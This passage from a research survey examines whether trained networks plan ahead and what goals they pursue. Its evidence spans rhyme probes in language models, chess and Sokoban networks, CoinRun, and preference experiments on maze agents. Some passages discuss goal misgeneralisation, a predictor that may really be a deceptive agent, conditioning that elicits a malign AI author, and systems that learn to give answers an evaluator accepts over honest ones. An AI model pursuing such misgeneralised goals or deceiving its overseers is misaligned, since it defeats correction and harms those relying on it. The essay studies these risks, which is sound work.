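| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3-27B's rhymes depended on the information it held at the line break. In the other models, the rhyme still depended on the rhyming word itself, so the information that the probes found had almost no effect on the output. In Gemma-3-27B, replacing a single layer switched the rhyme in up to 63 per cent of completions, and five attention heads accounted for most of the effect. These figures come from only five pairs of prompts, and the single-layer result varied from 40 to 90 per cent between pairs.

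Size alone evidently doesn't explain where a model stores its plan, since Llama-3.1-70B is much larger than Gemma-3-27B. These results also make it hard to draw conclusions from studies that only read a model's internal numbers, which include most of the work on longer plans.

### How far ahead, and how many alternatives?

Information that helps a model predict one word often helps with later words too, so the model can appear to look ahead without preparing for those words. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) calls this incidentally useful information "breadcrumbs", and calls computing information specifically for later words "pre-caching". It found little pre-caching in models the size of GPT-2, and more in larger ones. *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) tested the newer Gemma 2. The features that best fitted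 the description of pre-caching contributed less to predicting later words than ordinary features did, which also suggests that the model relies on breadcrumbs.

Researchers can extract only fairly coarse information about longer stretches of upcoming text. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to reconstruct the next paragraph from the internal numbers of Llama-3.2-3B at a paragraph break. Their reconstructions were about as close to the real paragraph as what the model wrote when it saw only the paragraph's first five tokens. Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, used 2,000 stories by four models with 24 to 32 billion parameters. Probes predicted the types of at least the next four events, such as a change in a relationship, better than base rates did. But the next event was the only one for which they beat programs that had read just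 the story so far. For later events, the probes may mostly have picked up foreshadowing in the text.

Whether a model trained only to predict plans ahead seems to depend heavily on the task. In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (September 2025), Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues trained small transformers on several tasks and measured how much information the models' computations before writing held about their later choices. This information fell to about a fifth of its initial value within ten tokens on an artificial grammar, but stayed high on a puzzle that required a route through a network of points. For short routes, the early computations held more information about the second intermediate point than about the first, as one might expect if the models worked backwards from the goal.

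They also tested whether the models represented alternative routes. Each puzzle had two correct routes and a decoy, with no intermediate points in common. In models trained on ordinary next-token prediction, the early computations shared 7.6 times as much information with the unused correct route as with the decoy. For longer routes, this ratio was 1.45, and the rate at which the models found a correct route fell from 92 to 60 per cent.

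This is weaker evidence of search than the competition between paths in the Sokoban network. The puzzle lists all the connections, so a model could register which points lead to the goal without comparing two routes. In *Before the Choice*, Sion (2026) points out more generally that reading an unchosen option from a model does not show that the model considered it. For instance, a probe that can tell which option the model chose may identify the other by elimination. In a test Sion designed to block some of these shortcuts, the probe was right 52.1 per cent of the time, not clearly better than guessing.

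Predictors can therefore learn to plan, but the plans that researchers have confirmed by intervention cover a phrase or a line of verse. The experiments didn't test the strongest current models, and several of the abilities they measured grew with scale. The confirmed plans also concern the model's own output. When a model arranges a line so that it can end in "rabbit", nothing in the experiments suggests that it is trying to affect the reader.

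### Predicting someone who has a goal

Much of the text that language models learn from was written by people who wanted something, such as to win an argument, sell a car or keep a power station running. To predict what these people write next, a model has to predict their choices. In the 2022 essay *Simulators*, the pseudonymous writer janus argued that we should therefore think of the model as a simulator of the characters in its text. The laws of physics produce people with goals but have no goals themselves. Similarly, a model could produce a ruthless negotiator in one conversation and a timid one in the next without being either.

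Suppose a model trained on many logs by grid operators has to continue one by an operator determined to keep the northern city supplied no matter what. An accurate continuation will contain the switching actions that operator would take. If we edit the log so that a line is out of service, the continuation should contain another way to supply the city. By Flint's definition, the simulated operator's behaviour is optimiser-like, and the model has to reproduce it to predict well. The model should also reproduce the operator's mistakes, for the reason Millidge gave in section 3.

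A model usually can't be sure who is writing, so it has to average over the possibilities:

P(next | text) = Σ P(writer | text) × P(next | text, writer).

Suppose the model gives an 80 per cent probability that the writer is a careful operator, who would take a certain dangerous action 1 per cent of the time, and a 20 per cent probability that the writer is a reckless one, who would take it 90 per cent of the time. It should then write the dangerous action with a probability of about 19 per cent. If it does, the action becomes part of the text and the probability that the writer is reckless rises to about 96 per cent. The model will probably go on to write more reckless actions, although nothing about its weights or the grid has changed. In a high-stakes domain, one unlucky sample could lead to a series of bad decisions.

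### Choosing what to predict

*Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), by Hubinger and others, considers how people could use a powerful predictor safely. The basic idea is to condition the predictor by giving it a context whose most likely continuation is useful. For example, a user might present the opening of a paper by an excellent safety researcher and let the model write the rest.

The danger is that the model may predict a different author from the one the user had in mind. Suppose one document in a thousand comes from an advanced AI system, and that such a system would write a certain brilliant paper with a probability of one in a hundred, while a human author would write it with a probability of one in a million. Given the paper, the odds are then about ten to one that an AI system wrote it. A good predictor would continue it as that system would, and if the system had harmful goals,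 the continuation could serve them. Asking for more impressive work increases this risk, because fewer humans could have written it.

The paper also discusses conditioning a model on something good having happened, so that it describes how people achieved it. This can work much better than just hoping for the good outcome, but mainly if the model thinks it fairly unlikely, substantially below 50 per cent, that a malign superintelligent AI already exists. Otherwise, the good news might itself be that AI's invention. (Section 10 covers predictors designed to avoid imitating agents altogether.)

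### Whose goal is it?

On the simulator view, the goal of supplying the northern city belongs to the operator in the log. The best argument for this is that the goal depends on the text. If we replace the log with one by an operator who treats all districts equally, the same weights will produce different choices.

There are also reasons to attribute some goals to the model. The model does the computing, so if predicting a planner requires planning, the model must contain a mechanism for planning. Hubinger and colleagues suggested in 2019 that a network might reuse such a mechanism for its own plans. Further training can also make a model play one character, such as a helpful assistant, in almost every conversation. Any goal the character always has is then a stable property of the system. Finally, a model that appears to be a predictor might really be a deceptive agent, which *Conditioning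 Predictive Models* lists among the risks of relying on the model.

An experiment that varies the character a model plays could distinguish some of these cases. A goal that belongs to a character should disappear when the model stops playing that character, whereas a goal of the model's own should push its outputs towards the same outcome across many unrelated characters, including some who would oppose that outcome. The rhyme experiments can't distinguish these cases, because a model that plans a rhyme and a model that predicts a poet who plans one would write the same couplet, and both might have the same features active at the line break.

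Whether the goal belongs to the model or to the simulated operator matters less once something acts on the output. If a scaffold reads each line of the operator's log and sends the commands to real switches, the southern lines will overload either way. The scaffold also feeds the results back into the log, so the simulated operator can respond to the real grid and correct for obstacles, and a system trained only to predict would then be steering the grid.

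Where the goal came from still matters to anyone trying to fix the system. Changing the log will remove a goal that came from it, at least until the text suggests another operator like the first, but a goal that training put into the weights will still be there in the next conversation.

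## Does learned competence survive outside the training distribution?

A simulated operator who is determined to keep the northern city supplied can do so on an unfamiliar grid only if the network writing the operator's commands still knows which switches help. The same holds for any other goal. In Flint's definition, an optimiser reaches its target from many starting points, and a network that gives erratic advice in new situations doesn't reach any target there, intended or not. Ability therefore has to carry over before optimiser-like behaviour can. (Section 7 covers what a system pursues if it stays competent.)

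Chess is a good domain for studying this question because the rules define exactly which moves are legal, engines can evaluate how good a move is, and researchers can set up positions that no ordinary game would produce.

### A strong chess player that doesn't search

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues trained a transformer with 270 million parameters to reproduce the evaluations of Stockfish, a chess engine that searches through future moves. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and used Stockfish to estimate the chance of winning after each legal move in each position, with 50 milliseconds per move. This gave them about 15 billion scored moves. The trained network estimates the same chances without searching, and a short program plays whichever legal move has the highest estimate. In Millidge's terms, Stockfish is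 a direct optimiser and the network is an amortised one.

The network reached a rating of 2895 against humans in fast games on Lichess. It also solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, although only 1.33 per cent of their starting positions had appeared in training. Memorised positions can't explain this performance, since almost every game soon reaches a position that was not in the training data.

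But against other programs, the same network's rating was only 2299. Within a single pool of players, a gap that large would mean the stronger player scores about 97 per cent against the weaker. Ruoss and colleagues suggest that the two pools may not be comparable, that humans resign lost games while programs play on, and that programs may punish the network's occasional tactical mistakes more severely. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, avoid the label "grandmaster" for networks of this kind because the evidence comes almost entirely from fast online games.

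The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. Its training data gave every position with a forced checkmate a 100 per cent chance of winning, however many moves the checkmate took. The network could therefore head for one checkmate, switch to another on the next move, and sometimes fail to win. To work around this, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish choose the move whenever the top five moves all scored above 99 per cent. So a player can judge almost every position well and still not reliably finish the game, even from familiar positions.

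### Boards that training never included

New positions from ordinary games are still inside the training distribution. To go outside it, Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) removed every board of two kinds from the same collection of games and trained a network of the same size on the rest (*Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*). One kind has more pieces of some type than a player starts with, such as three white queens. In the other, one player has two bishops on squares of the same colour. Both arise in real games only when a pawn reaches the far side of the board and becomes another piece. These boards made up 0.43 per cent of the data, leaving more than 525 million for training.

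This network outputs a move directly instead of scoring the legal ones. It chooses from all 1,968 moves that a piece could make somewhere on a board, with no filter for legality, so it can break the rules. This design makes it a weaker player (its Lichess rating is about 1550) than the best network from Ruoss and colleagues, but it lets researchers test separately whether the network has learned the rules and whether it plays well.

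Mészáros and colleagues recorded how often the network's move was legal and how often it matched the move Stockfish preferred after a deep search. Most tests used 1,000 boards. On the most extreme boards, Black has only a king, while White has a king, two to four rooks and three to fifteen knights.

| Test positions | Legal moves | Matches the engine's best move |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary positions | 100% | 56.3% |
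| Too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% |
| Two bishops on the same colour | 97.6% | 30.6% |
| Shuffled starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% |
| Extra knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% |
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% |
| Puzzles with the removed kinds of board | 99.6% | 67.7% |

The network still follows the rules well in unfamiliar positions. On a board full of knights, only about one in thirty of the moves it can output is legal, by a rough count, yet it chooses a legal one nine times out of ten. In the unfamiliar puzzles, it made four illegal moves, all attempts to move a pinned piece (one that shields its own king). It handled the other 338 positions with a pinned piece correctly.

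One plausible explanation is that legality depends mostly on how each piece moves and what stands in its way, so whatever the network learned about one knight applies to each of fifteen. But the best move can depend on the whole board, and the clues that usually identify it may point to the wrong move when the mix of pieces is unusual.

### How bad are the moves?

Some of the drop from 56.3 to 2.0 per cent probably comes from the measure. The puzzles are the fairest comparison because each has only one good move at every step. The network played the entire solution correctly in 54.7 per cent of the puzzles on unfamiliar boards, compared with 58.8 per cent of the ordinary ones.

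Other positions have many good moves, so a player can choose well without matching the engine's top-ranked move. In the shuffled starting positions, the network's move was among the engine's top ten 88.8 per cent of the time. These positions have at most 20 legal moves, and Mészáros and colleagues count only about 12 as likely choices. A random pick from those 12 would land in the top ten about 83 per cent of the time, so the network did only slightly better than chance on this estimate.

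A player with an extra queen is usually winning, and several moves may force checkmate. Ruoss and colleagues scored all forced checkmates equally in their training data and broke ties arbitrarily, so a network trained on that data had little chance to learn which one Stockfish would rank highest.

Even so, the network did poorly on the most extreme boards. Such a board has about 65 legal moves, again by a rough count, so a random legal move would match the engine's top move about 1.5 per cent of the time and one of its top ten about 15 per cent of the time. The network's rates were 2.0 and 13.8 per cent. It still followed the rules for moving pieces, but by this measure its choice among the legal moves was no better than chance.

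The equivalent on the electricity grid would be a neural network that recommends only permitted switching actions in an emergency but chooses badly among them. An operator who checked only whether each action was permitted would miss the problem.

### Whole games under changed conditions

Games are a better test of quality because they have results. Mészáros and colleagues entered their network in tournaments against five versions of Stockfish, all set to a low skill level but still able to search. In standard chess, the network came third out of six and scored 61 per cent. In Chess960, which shuffles the starting positions of the pieces behind the pawns, it came fifth and scored 36 per cent. These games began after Stockfish had played ten moves for each side, so the network also struggled after the opening moves.

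The network's Lichess rating hardly differed between the two games, at 1550 and 1571. Mészáros and colleagues suggest that human opponents also rely on memorised openings and familiar patterns, whereas an engine searches each position afresh. However, humans were the opponents in only 14 per cent of the fast standard games, compared with 57 per cent of the Chess960 games, so the tournament is the more reliable comparison.

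The network did worst in Horde, where White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing them all. It finished last against engines built for chess variants, winning 76 of 500 games, 45 of them as Black. (The paper's text gives 76 as the number of wins as Black, but its results table shows that 76 is the total for both colours.) The network could not have inferred the new objective, because its only input is the board position and its weights are fixed. Capturing pieces is usually a good idea in ordinary chess too, so what the network had learned there still helped it as Black in Horde.

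### Skills that fade without practice

Good puzzle results don't guarantee good play either. Miłosz and colleagues further trained a Leela network related to the one in section 4. A version trained further only on puzzles improved the most at solving them, but its playing strength fell by roughly 260 rating points.

They also trained versions of the network through self-play. Without a penalty to keep its moves varied, the network settled on a single line of play. It became better at finding short checkmates, but the typical probability that it would produce a complete five-move checkmate fell to 7 per cent of its original value. Penalising the network for dropping moves that the original network had rated as promising prevented this.

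This could matter a great deal for the outcome-trained grid network. As it gets better at preventing overloads, it will encounter fewer severe emergencies in its practice runs, and its skill at handling them could fade just when its average score is highest. Engineers can counter this by starting some runs in the middle of an emergency.

### A plan that fades with distance

The Sokoban network from section 4 plans by a general method, extending a path for each box one square at a time, but its final layers accept only one board size. It was trained only on 10×10 boards with four boxes. In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the final layers with a simple read-out of the next move, without retraining the layers that plan. The modified network solved 64 of 484 levels that were larger in both dimensions, compared with 221 of 486 levels within the original limits. The read-out may explain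 some of the failures, since its output matched that of the original final layers only about 78 per cent of the time on familiar boards of medium difficulty.

Zig-zag levels are long but straightforward. The network solved every one up to 15×15 and failed on every larger one, however much computation time it had.

In their 2025 paper, Taufeeque and colleagues found that the network's plan dies out after 10 to 15 squares because the numbers that mark a path shrink as the path gets longer. When they multiplied the weights that update and maintain the plan by a constant slightly above one, the network solved a 40×40 level, sixteen times the area of its training boards. The same change raised the limit on zig-zag levels from 15 to 25. The main text gives the constant as 1.4, but the appendix that describes the experiment gives 1.2 and shows that 1.4 left the plan stuck in a loop.

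A simplified calculation shows why the constant matters so much. Suppose the signal keeps 80 per cent of its strength at each square. After 15 squares, 3.5 per cent is left, and after 40 squares almost nothing. Multiplying the signal by 1.2 at each square raises the fraction kept to 96 per cent, so about a fifth of it survives 40 squares. Multiplying by 1.4 raises the fraction to 112 per cent, so the signal grows with distance until it is far larger than any correction.

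Training produced a method that works on boards of any size, but weights that were only strong enough for small ones. The network could not steer a box across a large board unaided, but one multiplication was enough to restore this ability, so the failure did not show that the network lacked the relevant ability. A little more training on larger boards might have the same effect, even if nobody understood the mechanism. Failure in an unfamiliar situation is therefore weak evidence about what a system could do after a small change.

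### Are language models lookup tables?

Cunningham (2026), in *The Lookup Table Theory of LLMs*, proposes that a language model succeeds at a task if and only if its training data contain sufficiently similar tasks. This implies that a task's rarity predicts a model's failures better than it predicts a human's. Cunningham's example is "chmess", a version of chess with slightly altered rules. Someone who plays chess well should play chmess almost as well, while a language model should play it far worse than it plays chess. The theory is about what models can do, unlike the shallow-circuits account in section 3, which is about how they work inside.

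Some evidence suggests that learned competence does not always survive outside the training distribution. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) gave general-purpose language models 500 well-known positions, 500 that followed ten random moves by each side, and 500 with pieces scattered at random. At its lowest reasoning setting, Google's Gemini 3 Flash made illegal moves in 0.2 per cent of the well-known positions and 51.6 per cent of the scattered ones. The rules are the same in both, so the model had evidently not learned them in a form that applies to every position.

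The network trained by Mészáros and colleagues did much better: about 10 per cent of its moves were illegal on boards at least as strange. It was trained on half a billion positions, none of which had fifteen knights. This suggests that a network trained on enough examples from a domain can learn rules that hold on boards unlike any in its training data, which a lookup table could not do.

Cunningham makes an exception for rare tasks that a model can split into common ones. Hardly anyone has asked for the product of 132 and 832 together with the capital of Bolivia, but each half is easy. This also explains why long tasks are hard. If each step independently has a 1 per cent chance of being too unfamiliar, a task with 100 steps has a 63 per cent chance of containing at least one such step.

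### The theory against the results of 2026

ARC-AGI-3 directly tests performance on rare tasks. It puts a system into small interactive games with no stated rules or goal. Pleiss and colleagues note that leading models scored below 1 per cent when it launched in March 2026. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 62.7 per cent, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, has since reached 100 per cent with a special test setup.

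Results in mathematics are even harder to explain if AI systems can only reproduce what people have written. AI systems have now solved some problems that mathematicians had left open for years, so there was no proof to copy.

Defenders of the theory can reply that a proof consists of many small steps, each similar to steps in published proofs. This may be true, but almost any task consists of familiar steps at some level of detail, so the theory then predicts little. The difficulty lies in finding the right steps and putting them in order, and a system that does this well is doing more than looking things up. The theory would be easier to test if its defenders specified in advance which tasks a model can split into familiar steps.

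The simple form of the theory is therefore wrong about the strongest systems of 2026, though it is still a reasonable guide to models that have to answer immediately.

### What a single pass can do

GPT-6 Astra's scores and the new proofs both took more than one pass through a network. The standard setup for ARC-AGI-3 lets the model keep notes as it plays. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) quotes ARC Prize's finding that Astra wrote a compact symbolic model of each game, including the positions of its parts and what each control did. Marcus, who has long advocated such models, thinks it is unknown how robust this ability is. Scores also depend on the software around the model. Constantin (2026) reports in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* that the same model scored 99.9 per cent when OpenAI's own setup replaced the standard one.

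Pleiss and colleagues measured the effect of reasoning more directly by running GPT-5 with minimal and with moderate effort. They scored each move by how much it worsened the player's position, in hundredths of a pawn, and counted an illegal move as a loss of 1,000. Moderate reasoning cut the average loss from about 850 to 299 on the scattered boards and from about 50 to 12 on the well-known ones. Because the ratio between the two losses grew, they argue that reasoning mainly amplifies memorisation. But the absolute gain was more than ten times as large on the scattered boards, so reasoning helped most where memory was least useful. The model also used about 17,000 tokens per move on those boards, compared with 3,400 on the well-known ones.

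Success at long reasoning is some evidence that single passes can handle new inputs, because each pass continues a text that nobody has written before, and enough of these steps must be sound for the whole to work. But it doesn't show that one pass could solve the whole problem. A load forecaster that answers in one pass can't write notes or notice a mistake and start again, so the chess networks are a better guide to its behaviour than GPT-6 Astra is.

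Outside checks can help even a weak model. In *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026), Tang tested RedPajama 3B, a small general-purpose language model, on chess puzzles. On its own, it made a legal move in 19.3 per cent of positions and a correct one in 1.2 per cent. When Tang gave it up to ten attempts and a program that rejected bad moves and explained why, the figures rose to 95.3 and 21.2 per cent. Ten attempts without feedback gave 50.8 and 2.0 per cent. Much of the improvement came from the checker, which used a chess engine that could have solved the puzzles itself. As with the unfamiliar boards, legal moves were much easier to produce than good ones. A grid operator could similarly use a simulator to reject any switching action that would overload a line.

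Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, argue that some unfamiliar inputs are beyond any network that relies on its weights alone. For instance, a network cannot learn from earlier training which power line failed this morning. They propose systems that detect when an input is unfamiliar, choose how to respond, use outside resources such as search and calculators, and check the result. Engineers who want a grid controller to cope with rare emergencies therefore have good reason to give it memory, tools and some ability to plan, but a controller with all three would no longer be non-agentic in most of the senses in section 1.

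## What does a trained system pursue in unfamiliar situations?

A network that stays competent on an unfamiliar grid may still protect the wrong lines, as in section 1. This failure is called goal misgeneralisation. Researchers first produced it in a simple video game and have since tried to predict which goal a network will pursue.

### The coin at the end of the level

In CoinRun, a character starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns a reward only by reaching a coin. For *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained a network on computer-generated levels with the coin always at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin to random places, the network still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and continued to the end of the level.

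The reward was correct, but going right and going to the coin earned the same amount in every training level, and going right seems to be easier to learn.

Langosco and colleagues based their definition on the test from section 2 that compares agent and device explanations. A policy misgeneralises its goal if it earns little reward in the new situation and, on average,

p_agent(τ) > p_device(τ),

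where τ is the path it takes and the two sides are the probabilities of that path under each kind of explanation. They tried this on a small grid. A policy that reliably went to the goal's old location counted as an agent with a probability of 0.9999. For a policy that had memorised one route and got stuck when it started elsewhere, the figure was 0.07. In larger worlds the calculation soon becomes impractical, because it has to cover every goal the policy might have.

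In a later study, *CoinRun* (2023), a network trained in the same way collected the coin in 59.13 per cent of the randomised levels, compared with 55.50 per cent for a baseline agent. The network was probably just better at surviving and picked up coins in passing, so its score could easily be misread as evidence that it sometimes pursued the coin.

It is also unclear whether the network has a single goal and, if so, which part contains it. Its actor chooses moves, and its critic estimates future reward to guide the actor's training. The critic's estimates were highest near the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. Langosco and colleagues then made the wall permeable. Even someone who understood the critic perfectly would have predicted that the actor would stop at the wall or go back to it, but it went straight through in all 114 trials.

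### Misdirected competence elsewhere

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define the term so that it covers systems trained without rewards. A model misgeneralises its goal if, in a new setting, it is capable of the intended task but its behaviour fits some other task. "Capable" means that a little tuning would make it do the intended task well. The model need not represent a goal internally or search for anything.

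In one experiment, a network had to visit coloured spheres in a particular order. During training, an expert bot often visited them in the right order, and the network learned to follow it. When the researchers substituted a bot that visited them in the wrong order, the network followed that one too and kept collecting penalties, even though it received its rewards as input. Doing nothing would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers flipped the network's view upside down, it got stuck, which did far less harm.

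Another example involves no reinforcement learning. Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten worked examples of arithmetic problems, each with exactly two unknowns whose values the model had to request. When they asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. Of the systems in these experiments, Gopher is the closest to a pure predictor like the load forecaster. But calling "ask at least one question" a goal is a loose use of the word, since a fixed habit describes the behaviour equally well.

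In a third example, the network's own skill created the unfamiliar situation. The network earned reward by chopping down trees, which grow back faster when more of them are standing, and it kept learning throughout. While it was clumsy, chopping faster always earned more reward. Once it became good at chopping, it cut down nearly every tree and then earned almost nothing for a long time before it learned to chop less. In another version, trees could not regrow once they were all gone, and the network cut them all down. Retraining could correct the mistake only in the version where the trees grew back, which is the difference between low and high stakes that Christiano describes.

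Shah and colleagues point out that they designed many of their examples to fail, so the examples are weak evidence of how common the problem is.

### A choice that training never offered

All these tests compare the intended goal with one or two rivals. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, measured agents' preferences among many objects and tried to predict them from each agent's training. They trained agents in small mazes to reach an object with a fixed colour and shape, such as a red cross. An agent earned 1 point for reaching the object and lost 0.1 points for each step that didn't reach it.

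Three colours and four shapes made 12 possible objects, and Brown and Young trained one agent with each object as its only goal. They then trained copies of each agent on a second goal, chosen from eight objects, which produced 96 more agents. The main analysis covers all 108, none of which had seen two objects in the same maze.

Each test maze contained two objects, and the researchers recorded which one the agent reached first, if it reached either. They added a new colour and two new shapes, making 24 objects and 276 possible pairs, and ran 100 mazes for each pair.

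One might expect the agents to behave erratically, or to go for whatever most resembled their latest goal. To find out whether their choices were at least consistent, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, using the Elo formula from chess ratings:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((V_B − V_A)/400)).

Here V_A and V_B are the scores of objects A and B. If A is 100 points ahead of B, the agent should choose A over B 64 per cent of the time. If B is also 100 points ahead of C, the agent should choose A over C 76 per cent of the time. No set of scores could describe an agent that chose crosses over rings, rings over diamonds and diamonds over crosses.

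Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. The scores identified the preferred object in 89.73 per cent of those remaining pairs, although nothing in training had required the agents to be consistent. The figure excludes near-ties, which are the hardest cases. It also averages over about 300 agents, including 190 extra ones whose training mazes could contain a second, worthless object, so some agents had practised telling two objects apart.

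### Salient features and early goals

Shape usually influenced the agents more than colour did. The cross had the strongest effect, and black, which was also the colour of the walls, had the weakest. An agent trained on red crosses strongly preferred crosses to red objects, while one trained on red diamonds mostly chose red objects.

This bias towards shape is not universal. Langosco and colleagues trained a network to reach a yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Which feature a network follows presumably depends on details of the images and the network, and nobody could predict it from the reward.

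Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on blue diamonds and then on red crosses still strongly preferred blue objects and diamonds, compared with an agent trained only on red crosses. When the two goals shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and valued the second goal's new feature much less than it otherwise would have.

Engineers sometimes train grid controllers in stages too, as with Junior and Senior in section 1. If the experts or programs that a network first imitates favour the northern city, that preference could survive a long period of reward training and show up only on an unfamiliar grid.

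### Predicting preferences from training

Brown and Young explain these effects with a method they call latent policy gradients. It replaces the network's 4.8 million weights with ten numbers, one for each colour and shape. In the simplest version, an object's value v is the value of its colour plus the value of its shape, and the agent reaches the object, if it is alone in the maze, with probability

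P = e^v / (1 + e^v).

The method then simulates training. It adjusts the ten numbers in small steps, each in the direction that most increases the agent's chance of reaching its training goal, until the goal's value reaches a ceiling. Fitting the ceiling to the data gives a value of about 1.43, which corresponds to the agent reaching the object 81 per cent of the time.

Suppose, for simplicity, that every value starts at zero, the ceiling is 1.4 and all features are equally easy to learn. Training on red diamonds gives "red" and "diamond" a value of 0.7 each. A red cross then already has a value of 0.7 because of its colour, so training on red crosses adds only another 0.7, split equally between "red" and "cross".

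| Training | Red | Diamond | Cross |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red diamonds | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Red diamonds, then red crosses | 1.05 | 0.7 | 0.35 |
| Red crosses only | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 |

The diamond keeps its value because nothing in the second stage reduces it. Red becomes more valuable, and the cross ends up with half the value it would have had without the earlier training.

The full method lets some features have more influence than others. The cross has about twice the strength of red and more than five times that of black. Training on one feature can also change the value of another. The method has 57 adjustable parameters, which all the agents share.

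When Brown and Young excluded mazes in which the agent reached neither object, the method identified the preferred object in 79 per cent of clear-cut pairs. A version using only the last stage of training did so in 72 per cent. A version without the order of the stages did almost as well as the full method, so what an agent trained on seems to matter much more than the order of training. Parameters fitted only to agents with one training goal also worked fairly well on agents with two, with about half the error of uniform guessing.

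These results all come from one type of network, one learning algorithm and one kind of maze, with a single training run for each agent.

### Is a ranking a goal?

Brown and Young's agents could choose consistently without having a plan or representing any outcome. If each colour and shape adds a fixed amount to a network's response to an object, and the network heads for whichever object produces the strongest response, its choices will automatically follow a ranking. The agents seem to work at least roughly this way, since adding up the values of features predicts their choices well.

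On average, the objects the agents ranked scored below the option of reaching nothing, which means the agents typically did not pursue most of them. Agents trained on more varied features pursued more objects.

An agent that reliably reaches crosses from new starting points in new mazes is still optimiser-like by Flint's definition. But we can't tell from the experiments whether it compares routes, as the Sokoban network appears to, or follows a set of local rules. Langosco and colleagues likewise say their experiments do not demonstrate mesa-optimisation.

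Brown and Young also used reward to train every agent to reach something, so their experiments show how a goal the agents already had generalised. The results bear directly on the outcome-trained grid network, but they provide very little evidence about whether a load forecaster, which was never trained to reach anything, would acquire a goal.

### Two goals with the same training record

Suppose engineers want the grid network to minimise the load on whichever line is closest to its limit (goal A). The network might instead learn to minimise the load on the northern line (goal B). The table below gives the load on each line, as a percentage of its limit, after each of two possible switching actions.

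| Situation | Switch 1 (north, south) | Switch 2 (north, south) | Goal A favours | Goal B favours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 90, 60 | 110, 50 | Switch 1 | Switch 1 |
| Training | 105, 70 | 95, 80 | Switch 2 | Switch 2 |
| Training | 98, 75 | 120, 40 | Switch 1 | Switch 1 |
| New | 85, 115 | 95, 90 | Switch 2 | Switch 1 |

In training, the northern line is always closer to its limit, so the two goals lead to the same switch every time. Even a million more cases like these would not show which goal the network has. After the data centres open in the south, a network with goal A keeps both lines within their limits, while one with goal B overloads the southern line.

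Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, use the term goal-environment ambiguity for cases where two objectives have the same set of best policies under every distribution used in training. They prove that if the environment is ambiguous between the intended goal and one that diverges badly from it elsewhere, a training method that could produce any system that performs optimally in training may produce one that pursues the wrong goal. They say this also applies to non-agentic question-answering systems, which may learn to give the answers an evaluator would accept instead of honest ones.

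The proof follows almost directly from the definitions, and "may" could mean one time in a million. Real training methods also favour some goals over others, as the agents' attraction to crosses shows. But a bias helps only if it favours the intended goal, and in this example goal B is arguably simpler, because a network can pursue it while looking at only one line.

### When the goal is known but the beliefs are not

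Even if engineers knew what a system was pursuing, they might be unable to predict what it would do. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, give the example of a medical AI that chooses between two treatments and has exact figures for how well each one works in its training population. Engineers then want to use it on patients who also take a second drug, which brings everyone's blood pressure to a level that only 40 per cent of the training patients had.

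In training, 40 per cent of patients given treatment 1 had this reading and did well, compared with 20 per cent of those given treatment 0. Sixty per cent of patients never had the reading, so the data don't show how they would respond to either treatment if the second drug gave them that reading. With the second drug, treatment 1 could therefore work for 40 to 100 per cent of patients, and treatment 0 for 20 to 80 per cent.

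Bellot and colleagues construct two world models that fit the training data equally well. In the first, treatment 1 works for 80 per cent of these patients and treatment 0 for 20 per cent. In the second, the figures are 40 and 80 per cent. An AI with the first model would choose treatment 1 and an AI with the second would choose treatment 0, although nobody could have told them apart by watching them in training.

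The uncertainty shrinks if the new condition was common in training. If 90 per cent of patients had had the reading, each range would be only 10 percentage points wide, and observers might be able to rule out one of the treatments. But Bellot and colleagues prove that observers can't rule out any decision if the AI learns only that its environment has changed, and not how.

These results assume that the AI pursues the patients' health, but it might instead pursue something that usually goes with health. Observers can still calculate limits on the AI's preferences if they know how closely the two are related in training, but the limits will be wider. If they know nothing about the relationship, they can't infer anything about what the AI will do next from its past behaviour.

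Brown and Young could predict agents' choices in unfamiliar situations fairly well because they fitted their method to hundreds of agents they had already tested outside the training distribution, rather than relying on training behaviour alone. Grid engineers could do the same in a simulator, but only for the kinds of change they think to simulate.

### Training on the cases that matter

If training cases can't separate two goals, the obvious remedy is to add some that can. Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the problem in CoinRun. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) investigated what happens when such cases are rarer.

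Suppose a simulated mouse earns 1 point for reaching cheese, and the cheese is in the corner in 999 of every 1,000 mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.001 points per maze on average. Ordinary training maximises the average score, so it may never correct such a small loss.

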